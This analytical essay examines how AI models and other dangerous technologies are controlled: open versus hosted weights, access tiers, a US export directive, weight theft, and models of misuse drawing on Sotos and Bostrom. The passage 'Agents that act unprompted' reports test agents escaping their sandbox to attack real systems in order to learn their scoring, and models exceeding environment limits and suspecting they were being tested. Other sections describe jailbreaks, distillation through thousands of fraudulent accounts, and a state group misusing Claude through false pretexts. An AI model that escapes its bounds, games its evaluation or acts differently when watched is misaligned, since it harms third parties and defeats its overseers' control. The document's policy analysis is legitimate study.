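Kimi K3 turned these arguments into a political dispute. Moonshot first offered the model through its own service on 16 July, and within a day it topped a widely watched coding ranking. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that on 17 July President Xi Jinping urged a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. American officials accused Moonshot of copying from American models, which it denied. The White House was reportedly considering a trade blacklist for Chinese AI companies, which would cut off American users without a licence.

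On 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter against sweeping restrictions. They argued that open weights support competition and security research, and that relying on a few closed suppliers creates single points of failure. The list of signatories grew from 25 to 50 within a day and included OpenAI and Google. Some signatories had an obvious commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft rents computers to them.

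Anthropic did not sign. In his reply, Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from such a ban, so its opposition is somewhat more credible. But it would also gain from his other proposals: tighter chip controls, action against large-scale copying of American models, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

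Amodei and the signatories disagreed mainly about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories said it does, but Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely, especially in biology, where defences take years. He wanted tests to settle the matter. Tests can measure what an AI model can do, but they are much less useful for predicting how fast hospitals or software companies would respond, and in Commey's model the speed of response matters as much as the AI's capabilities.

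Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China would therefore have to take part. He thought China might do so because biological weapons threaten it too.

### China becomes more cautious

By the end of the year Chinese companies and officials had become somewhat more cautious. In August Z.AI, a Beijing developer, carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. In October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, Ding and Anderson report. Under the draft, companies might also face limits on deploying "world-leading" language models abroad. Alibaba then released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, though it kept publishing smaller models.

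The Chinese government's motives seem partly strategic. An analyst at the security firm TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards cyber capabilities as assets that need tighter export controls. An export ban on those grounds would reduce the risk from open weights by keeping the strongest models away from foreign criminals, but it would not reassure anyone who worries mainly about the Chinese state, which could still use them.

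In December DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on releasing models. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describe three levels, which the company assigns separately for cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Level | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
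|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | No special conditions |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | A check against the company's red lines, strict precautions, explicit approval and tests without guardrails; it also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Documented evidence that the remaining risk is well below the red lines |

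Requiring tests without guardrails for open-weight candidates is sensible, because a misuser would run them that way. But DeepSeek judges its own models and keeps the evidence for L3 in internal records, so outsiders would have to trust it. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models (3.6 per cent) that nine large Chinese companies had released up to September 2026. The companies may have tested more models without publishing the results.

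The policy's lower levels also compare each model with what others have already published, and set no fixed limit on danger. This is reasonable for a single company, since withholding a model achieves little if a better one is already available. But it lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone who follows the same rule. If a rival published a model that completed the institutes' simulated attack six times in ten, DeepSeek could class a model that completed it five times in ten as L1 for cyber attacks and publish it without special conditions.

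## AI models kept on the developer's servers

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all customers worldwide in response to a US government order received that afternoon. It could do so because the weights were on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners run. Moonshot could not have withdrawn Kimi K3 once people had downloaded it.

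The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights in central custody, but hundreds of millions of people may still be able to use the model. The developer therefore has to guard the weights and decide who may send requests, and for what purposes.

### What custody allows

A dealer loses most of his influence over a rifle once he has sold it, but the developer of a hosted model handles every request. It can therefore link each request to an account, keep a record, and refuse one request while answering the next. It can close the account of a customer who misuses the model. It can also fix the safeguards for all users at once, which no manufacturer can do for missiles already in a depot.

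When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, it described them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, while only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies got Mythos 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. If one detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model answers instead and the user is notified. At launch this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

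Even an accurate classifier mostly stops harmless sessions, because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 sessions in a million are malicious, and the classifier catches 99 per cent of them but also flags 4 per cent of the harmless ones. It would stop 99 attacks and about 40,000 harmless sessions, or roughly 400 for every attack. Closing every flagged account would drive away many honest customers, so passing the request to a weaker model instead is a sensible compromise. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 in November than with the previous version, and said the safeguards were just as robust.

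Users can sometimes get a forbidden answer by tricking a model or its classifiers, which is known as a jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of answer and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, though Britain's AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every jailbreak, so it tries to make them slow and expensive to find, so that it can catch people in the attempt. This strategy depends on keeping the model on the developer's servers, where every attempt passes through the developer's systems. Someone who has downloaded a model can experiment in private for as long as they like.

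The developer can study those attempts only if it keeps a record of what people write. Anthropic began storing all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from businesses that had paid for a service that stored nothing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reported that customers objected. Anthropic responded with a system that runs automated monitoring on records in the customer's own storage. In November it was still testing this system with a few large companies.

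### Who gets the stronger models

In April 2026 only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's first model of this class, Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI was already giving models with fewer restrictions to users who passed stricter identity checks. By October Anthropic had moved much closer to OpenAI's approach, and an independent researcher with a paid account could apply.

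Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's guide to its Daybreak programme set out the current rules. Both distinguish defensive work, such as analysing malicious software, from penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weak points.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | What the developer asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real | Photo ID or business registration, a description of the work, secure logins |
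| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits flaws | Evidence of professional standing, staff background checks, tighter security |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | An in-depth review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some general models, but not the newest | Identity check and, for individuals, a physical security key |
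| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on the strongest general ones | Separate approval and stronger verification |

Approved users still face restrictions. In all three tiers, Anthropic bans extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Its biology safeguards also stay on. OpenAI requires further approval for its most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber.

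The tiers work much like a gun licence, in that applicants must pass a check, have a genuine reason and meet storage conditions. But the developer both approves applicants and is the only supplier, so an applicant can't alter a licence and show it to a careless seller, as GAO's investigators did when seeking radioactive materials. Anthropic also prefers evidence it can check, such as an entry in a public register, and usually rejects a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile.

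Other checks are less strict. Organisations attest to many of their own security measures, including background checks on staff. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days, which leaves little time to investigate applicants. Someone with a real passport, a plausible job and bad intentions could probably get access, just as a patient applicant with a clean record can get a gun.

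Both companies also try to prevent diversion. OpenAI forbids customers from reselling access or building it into products for others. Anthropic lets approved security firms use the model for clients after a separate review, but only the firm's own staff may operate it and the client may see only finished work. Anthropic may refuse an organisation if someone could divert the capabilities or a government could force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police.

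A developer can also let customers use a model for a specific task without giving them general access to it. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that large business customers could use Mythos 5 to scan their own code for flaws and suggest repairs without joining the verification programme. A bank can check its software this way without anyone there having an unrestricted hacking tool, though such a scanner is less useful for unusual problems.

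Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. In June the US government briefly took that decision away from one of them.

### The directive of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the company's chief executive told officials about it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

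In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the security concern in detail. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so only a complete shutdown was certain to comply. A bank card or an internet address gives some idea of where a customer is, but using location to infer nationality would misclassify both an Indian student in Boston and an American in Delhi. Many requests also come from software that a business runs for all its staff, so Anthropic sees the business's account rather than the individual user.

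The legal basis was unusual. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two provisions that the letter relied on:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets officials tell a particular company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

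Mayer Brown doubted that these provisions extended that far. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked it. The department had also used a rule about particular countries' intelligence services to restrict all foreigners.

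Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, also described the controls as unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The objection about remote access seems the strongest. In the encryption disputes of the 1990s, officials were trying to stop code from leaving the country, whereas Fable 5's weights stayed on the developer's servers and customers abroad received only the model's answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but the department lifted it soon afterwards, which makes a ruling on these questions less likely.

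By Anthropic's account, the evidence of danger was thin. The company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the department lifted the order after 18 days, which suggests that it no longer thought the danger serious.

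Acting first has some merit when a model is hosted, because the authorities can reverse a mistake. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as officials feared, 18 days without it would have been a minor loss. But officials could have asked Anthropic to block the particular technique, which the company eventually did. Its new classifier stops the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

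Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was initially restored only to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic discussed access for its foreign partners with the government. For a time, a French engineer at an approved American company could use the model to look for flaws, but a French company could not use it to defend its own network. Allied customers had done nothing to cause the shutdown, and their governments had no part in deciding when it would end.

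An order limited to Mythos would be easier to obey today, since individual applicants now have to prove their identity. It would still be difficult, because a driving licence doesn't show nationality and Anthropic verifies an organisation without checking the passport of everyone who works there.

### False purposes and false accounts

People had evaded controls on the holder well before these tiers existed. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. The group claimed to work for a legitimate security firm that was testing its clients' defences, and divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of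 the work.

Because the model ran on its own servers, Anthropic was able to detect the campaign in September and ban the accounts, but only after the intruders had succeeded in a few cases. It also warned the victims. Outsiders have had to rely largely on Anthropic's description of the attack, and some security researchers complained that it contained too little technical detail for them to check.

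It took those operators almost no effort to lie about their purpose. It would take more now, because someone asking to do penetration testing has to produce accreditations or evidence of past work. That should stop most criminals. But a state intelligence service could set up a real security firm, recruit someone at an existing one or steal an approved user's login. The requirement for physical security keys addresses only the theft.

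The second method of evasion is to use many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid rivals to distil Claude. TechInformed reported in February that none of the three had responded publicly. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee, according to the legal site Just Security.

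The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, no more than a busy programmer might produce. Anthropic therefore had little chance of spotting the copying by examining accounts individually, and had to look for connections between them. Checking every customer's passport would make it much harder to create 24,000 false accounts, but it would also burden millions of legitimate users.

Keeping a model's weights on the developer's servers does not prevent distillation, which gives the copier a new model with some of the original's abilities and none of its safeguards. The copier may then publish the new model, which is one reason open-weight models can follow closed ones within months. Anthropic has said its newer techniques cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. A cut of that size would leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million exchanges from a campaign of 16 million. Whether this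 is enough to train a useful copy depends on the subject and on how good the copier's own model already is.

### Stolen weights

Theft of the weights is worse, because the thief gets the complete model and escapes all of the developer's controls, including identity checks, request logs and account closures. A thief with enough chips to run the model can use it as freely as someone who has downloaded an open one.

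The weights of a leading model are large, which gives the defenders a modest advantage. The time needed to copy them over a network is:

time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

Developers of hosted models rarely publish the size of their files, but Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes give a rough idea. At one gigabit per second, sending a file that size would take a thief about three and a half hours. If the developer limited unexplained outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, it would take more than 14 days, giving the security team much longer to notice. The limit would not stop an employee who could reach the servers with a portable drive.

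In 2024, RAND researchers identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing staff to attacking suppliers. They described five levels of security, ranging from one that would stop amateurs to one that would withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. They thought a developer could not reach the highest level without government help.

Developers have promised considerably less than that. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had adopted more than 100 security measures for its strongest models, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve some kinds of access. The standard it aimed for was meant to protect against criminal groups and most insiders, but not a determined attack by a major state. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made their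 own commitments to protect weights, and the details are also mostly voluntary. California requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, and European law requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, but neither sets a standard as specific as the IAEA's threshold of eight kilograms of plutonium.

LLaMA, an early AI model from Meta, leaked much as the Unix code had. In February 2023 Meta offered the model's weights to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Meta had checked who the applicants were, but anyone who received the files could copy them.

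### Agents that act unprompted

Stolen weights are still inert on the thief's disk, but a running model may not be, particularly if it is working as an agent. An agent carries out a long task using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and it chooses most of the steps itself after a person sets the goal.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Some agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face's real systems. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. It concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

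Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this. No impostor had obtained access and no thief had taken the weights. Better identity checks would have made no difference, because the holder was the developer itself, which would pass any background check. The argument for controlling holders assumes that a person decides to use the artefact, which then does what that person intends. That assumption fits a rifle better than it fits a model that can take unrequested steps towards its owner's goal.

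Keeping the models on its own servers helped OpenAI less than one might expect. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hosting a model lets a developer see everything it does, but only if a person or a reliable automated system is checking. After 20 July, OpenAI could act to contain the agents on its servers, which would have been much harder if hundreds of strangers had been running them.

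Developers can train models to respect limits, with some success. Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened test environment, and most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out of it. Help Net Security reports how often each model used files or login details from outside the environment.

| Model | Share of tasks in which it went outside the environment |
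|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39 per cent |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21 per cent |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 per cent |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3 per cent |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1 per cent |

The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent took about five months. The tasks were designed to tempt the models, so the rates in ordinary work should be much lower. But Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic admits that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Even a low rate can produce many cases. An agent that oversteps its limits once in 10,000 tasks would do so about 100 times a day at a company that runs a million tasks daily.

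Whoever operates an agent therefore has to control the running system as well as the people with access to it. The operator can restrict which networks the agent reaches, give it only the passwords its task requires, make it wait for human approval before risky steps, and keep a way to stop it that the agent cannot disable. A licensing authority could make such precautions a condition of access, much as it requires gun owners to have a locked cabinet. The developer of a hosted model can enforce some of these precautions from its own servers. People who run a downloaded model have to set up all of them themselves, and may not know how or may not bother.

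## How many failures can be tolerated, and when that calls for a single controller

Licensing officers sometimes approve the wrong applicant, inspectors miss a hidden plant, and users trick an AI developer's classifiers. A society can tolerate these failures if each one does limited harm. If a single failure could kill millions, even a system that rarely fails may not be safe enough, and some people conclude that only a central authority should have the artefact. A simple model helps show when that conclusion follows.

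### A model of misuse

Suppose that N people hold the artefact, that each has a chance p of attempting to misuse it in a given year, and that controls stop a share c of the attempts. Then:

successful misuses per year = N × p × (1 − c)

chance of none in T years = e^(−N × p × (1 − c) × T)

Here e is about 2.718, and the second formula assumes that attempts are independent. If a million people hold the artefact and each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting misuse each year, there will be one attempt a year on average, or about 100 in a century.

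| Share of attempts stopped | Expected successes in a century | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 10 | Over 99.99 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 1 | 63 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.1 | 9.5 per cent |
| 99.99 per cent | 0.01 | 1 per cent |

With a million holders, controls would have to stop about 99.99 per cent of attempts to keep the chance of even one success in a century near 1 per cent. Without any controls, the number of holders would have to fall to about 100. Having 10,000 holders and controls that stop 99 per cent of attempts would also work. Central custody reduces the number of holders (N), background checks mainly reduce the chance that a holder makes an attempt (p), and locks, monitoring and police work raise the share of attempts stopped (c). A tenfold cut in N, in p or in the share of attempts that get through (1 − c) reduces the risk by the same amount, so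 the sensible choice is whichever is cheapest for the artefact.

How large c has to be depends on how many successes people will put up with:

share that controls must stop = 1 − (tolerable successes ÷ expected attempts)

Societies tolerate many firearm deaths, so a permit law that prevents a quarter of gun killings counts as a success. If there were one attempt a year and each could destroy a city, controls that stopped a quarter of them would still leave about 75 cities destroyed in a century. Nobody has shown that any control on firearms, missiles or radioactive sources comes close to stopping 99.99 per cent of attempts.

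### Sotos on how long civilisations last

A doctor, Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used almost the same model to ask how long a civilisation survives once many people can end it. He wanted to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. He left out c and counted only people who could both make a weapon and deliver it despite existing defences. The time by which a civilisation has an even chance of having ended is then:

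median survival in years ≈ 0.7 ÷ (N × p)

Sotos estimated that about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, could start a civilisation-ending nuclear war. Even with so few, a median lifetime of 1,000 years for civilisation requires each leader's chance of starting such a war to be no more than 0.035 per cent a year. If a million people could end civilisation and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in a given year, the median would be about 700 years. With 10,000 people and a yearly chance of one in 10 million each, the cumulative risk would reach 1 per cent in about ten years. If the number of people with the ability grows by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

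Sotos based his estimates of N on a database of medical research. Between 2008 and 2015, about 1.56 million names appeared on scientific papers about genetic techniques, and about 180,000 of them appeared on five or more. He concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms, and the technique that would let them end civilisation is hypothetical. In his most worrying scenario, a million hospital employees routinely write custom viruses to treat cancer. If any of them could turn that skill into a civilisation-ending weapon, p would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk under 1 per cent for ten years. He thinks this may be impossible, given human nature.

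However, nobody could find out in time whether p was that low. If N people have had an ability for T years and none has misused it, the highest value of p that fits the record, with 95 per cent confidence, is roughly 3 ÷ (N × T). A million people would have to go 3,000 years without an incident to show that p was below one in a billion. The calculation is therefore a poor forecast, but it shows how much would depend on a number that society could not measure.

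### What the model gets wrong

The model does not account for the fact that people who want to cause harm look for the means to do it. An average chance of one in a million could describe a million slightly dangerous people, or one determined attacker and 999,999 harmless people. If an authority picked 100 holders at random, it would almost certainly exclude the attacker, but he would apply for a place, train for the job or befriend a holder. Sotos notes that a person who acquires the skill specifically to end civilisation has a p of 1, which reduces the median survival time to zero. A small group of holders is safer only if selection keeps such people out.

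Screening also changes p, which the model treats as fixed. If a background check rejected 90 per cent of people who would attempt misuse and 5 per cent of everyone else, attempts would fall by 90 per cent, while the number of holders would fall by only about 5 per cent. The benefit disappears if rejected applicants can get the artefact elsewhere, and the check doesn't stop people who become dangerous after passing it.

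Attempts are not independent either, since one attack may inspire others and a war may give many holders a motive at once. If one success is expected in a century and attempts are independent, the chance of none is 37 per cent. If the century is instead equally likely to be calm, with no successes, or violent, with two expected, the average is still one, but the chance of none rises to 57 per cent. Clustering therefore makes a century with no successes more likely, but it also makes a bad century worse. Sotos claims that letting p vary around its average can only shorten survival. This is true when p differs between holders, but not when the average itself is uncertain.

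Defences can also improve. If the chance of a successful misuse starts at 1 per cent a year and better defences reduce it by 5 per cent each year, the chance that one ever happens is about 18 per cent. If the yearly chance stays at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one successful misuse is 63 per cent over the first century and keeps rising after that. Reducing the number of holders for a few decades may therefore be worthwhile even if nobody can keep the number low for ever, provided that people use the time to build defences.

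### When one controller is safer than many

A single controller can also misuse the artefact. If the chance that it does so is 1 per cent a year, the chance of abuse at some point in a century is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

This is the same as the risk from a million holders under controls that stop 99 per cent of attempts. If q is the controller's yearly chance of abuse, concentration makes a misuse less likely when:

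q < N × p × (1 − c)

With a million uncontrolled holders, the right-hand side is one a year, so a single controller with a q of 1 per cent is a hundred times safer than the holders. If ordinary controls stop 99.9 per cent of attempts, the right-hand side falls to 0.1 per cent a year, and the same controller is ten times more dangerous than the holders. A single controller is therefore most attractive where ordinary controls are weak.

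The comparison also has to include how much harm each kind of misuse does, and the risk that remains outside the controller's reach from thieves and secret makers:

q × harm from the controller + outside risk < N × p × (1 − c) × harm from a holder

One person with a gun can do relatively little harm. Suppose a country with 150 gun killings a year confiscated every gun and thereby prevented all of those killings. If its government then had a 1 per cent chance each year of using its monopoly of force to kill 15,000 people, the expected number of deaths would be unchanged. But one person with a pathogen that could kill millions can do so much harm that a fairly untrustworthy controller might still be the lesser danger.

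Sometimes the two sides are about equal, and concentrating control mainly changes the kind of risk. A private attacker may do all the damage in a few months, while a controller that abuses its position may stay in power for decades because nobody else has the means to resist it. People can reasonably disagree about which is worse, and the formula does not determine the answer.

The value of q depends on how much the central body controls. An office that can only refuse licences has far less power to abuse than a body that holds every copy of the artefact. Under central rules, most of the risk still comes from the holders, but the authority's powers of search and punishment add some. Experience is also a poor guide to q, because a controller with a clean record of 50 years could still have an almost 6 per cent chance of abuse each year, by the same 95 per cent standard.

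### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom makes the best-known argument for much stronger central powers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make, so that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass.

In this version of history, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers the method in the 1930s and wants to keep it secret. He can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing unless he tells them why, which spreads the secret. The government could close physics departments, but some of the dismissed researchers would work out the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. The materials are too common for input controls to work, and almost everyone is a potential holder.

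Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. His hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one technology that will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless people leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

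- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

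Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause such destruction might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be. It might take one attacker to devastate civilisation, or a thousand, or a million. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, halving the number of attackers moves it by about 0.3 of a step. If the plausible range for the number needed covers three to six steps, halving changes the outcome in only 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

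He therefore turns to preventive policing. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be impossible to deter, which in a world of 8 billion means more than 8,000 people. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy one city and police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 cities would still be destroyed. Police would have to stop 99.9999 per cent to have about a 99 per cent chance of saving every city. If each attacker could release a pathogen that killed billions, police would need at least that higher success rate.

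Bostrom illustrates what this might require by describing a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems analyse the recordings and alert officers, who can send police or a drone. He calculates that at $140 a person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He argues that governments might have to build such a system in advance, because instructions for a weapon could spread within hours or days.

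Bostrom adds global governance because one government's refusal to police its citizens could endanger everyone. In the misuse model, controls that stop 99.99 per cent of attempts by the million holders keep the risk over a century to 1 per cent. If one country has 1 per cent of the holders and no controls, the risk rises to about 64 per cent, nearly all of it from that country. This is a strong argument for applying the same standard everywhere, but a weaker one for a single enforcer, because many governments could in principle apply one standard and check each other. For the purposes of this argument, Bostrom would accept either powerful international institutions or one dominant superpower.

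His case for universal surveillance depends on a technology that may never appear, though readers sometimes take him to be recommending it now. For the near future he suggests narrower measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own machines. This is much like keeping an AI model on its developer's servers.

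He also acknowledges that a world government could be a "single point of failure" and that a surveillance system kept in reserve would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. One safeguard he mentions is to require several independent bodies to consent before the system can operate. If two bodies each had a 1 per cent yearly chance of consenting to abuse, and their decisions were independent, the chance that both did so in the same year would be 0.01 per cent, or about 1 per cent over a century. Two agencies whose heads answered to the same president would offer much less protection.

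### Objections to Bostrom

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, worries that surveillance and policing could radicalise people and increase the number who want to destroy civilisation. In the model, a rise in c would then also raise p. The objection is serious if surveillance works only moderately well, because a system that stopped half of all attempts but doubled their number would achieve nothing. It matters less if surveillance works very well, because a system that stopped 99 per cent of attempts but tripled their number would still reduce successes by 97 per cent. Ćirković illustrates the effect with a character from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*,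 whom persecution turns against humanity, but does not estimate how large the effect would be.

He proposes two alternatives, which he considers additions to Bostrom's list. One is to deradicalise potential attackers and resist totalitarian movements. The other is to map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can recognise and avoid dangerous lines of work. Such a map could give governments more warning, but attackers could also use it to decide where to look, which is the same problem Szilard faced.

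In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) takes the hypothesis seriously but points out that the laws of physics alone do not determine whether a simple method of mass destruction exists. For example, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can respond to it. A society can therefore make itself less vulnerable by investing in defences. But Nielsen explains that markets supply too little protection, because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it.

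He also argues that a society could be vulnerable without knowing it. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but a little oxygen and an intense spark could start one that spread across the sand, because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Nobody would suspect the danger until chemistry had advanced far enough for someone to start the fire deliberately.

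### Weapons that favour attack

An online essay, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, uses similar reasoning to argue that advanced AI calls for a central authority. It predicts that advanced AI will help people make weapons that are far cheaper to use than to defend against, and that training an AI model of a given ability will keep getting cheaper. Deterrence can work among a few holders who know each other and have much to lose, but it breaks down as their number grows. If defence is also too expensive, the only remaining option is to stop the weapons from spreading. An authority has to do this early, while few actors can build the necessary AI, and it must be strong enough to stop the others.

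The essay's weakest claim is that the cost of defence grows exponentially with the number of threats while the cost of attack grows only in proportion. Its examples are an attacker who releases two pandemics at once, and one who avoids missile defences by hiding a bomb in a shipping container. Sotos similarly argues that if a million different biological attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, people would be exposed for a million years. Both arguments assume that every attack needs its own defence, but cleaning indoor air, for example, removes many kinds of airborne pathogen at once. Attackers benefit from choosing the least protected target, but this doesn't show that the cost of defence must grow exponentially.

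Even if the argument is sound, it does not lead to a single controller. The essay expects the United States and China to take over their leading AI developers and then jointly keep dangerous capabilities from everyone else. Ordinary people could still use AI for purposes such as medicine, through systems that the authorities monitored. If each government independently had a 1 per cent chance of abusing its position each year, the chance that at least one did so within a century would be 87 per cent. Each government would also need a way to verify that the other was keeping the agreement, which is especially hard with AI.

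The essay accepts that billions of people would then depend on a few rulers, but argues that this is probably tolerable. Advanced AI would create so much wealth that even rulers who were only slightly generous could give everyone a very good life. The rulers could protect this arrangement by threatening to retaliate against any ruler who tried to end it. But the threats would have to involve the catastrophic weapons that the monopoly was meant to stop anyone from using.

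A commenter below the essay takes the opposite view, that many people enjoy power over others more than generosity. The commenter argues that rulers began to take ordinary people seriously once a peasant with a firearm could kill a knight, so cheap weapons that favour attack protect the weak. This argument may have some merit for rifles, which a crowd can aim at a particular oppressor, but it has very little for an engineered pandemic, which one person could release without anyone else's consent and which would kill the weak along with the powerful.

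## The dangers of central control, and ways to contain harm without it

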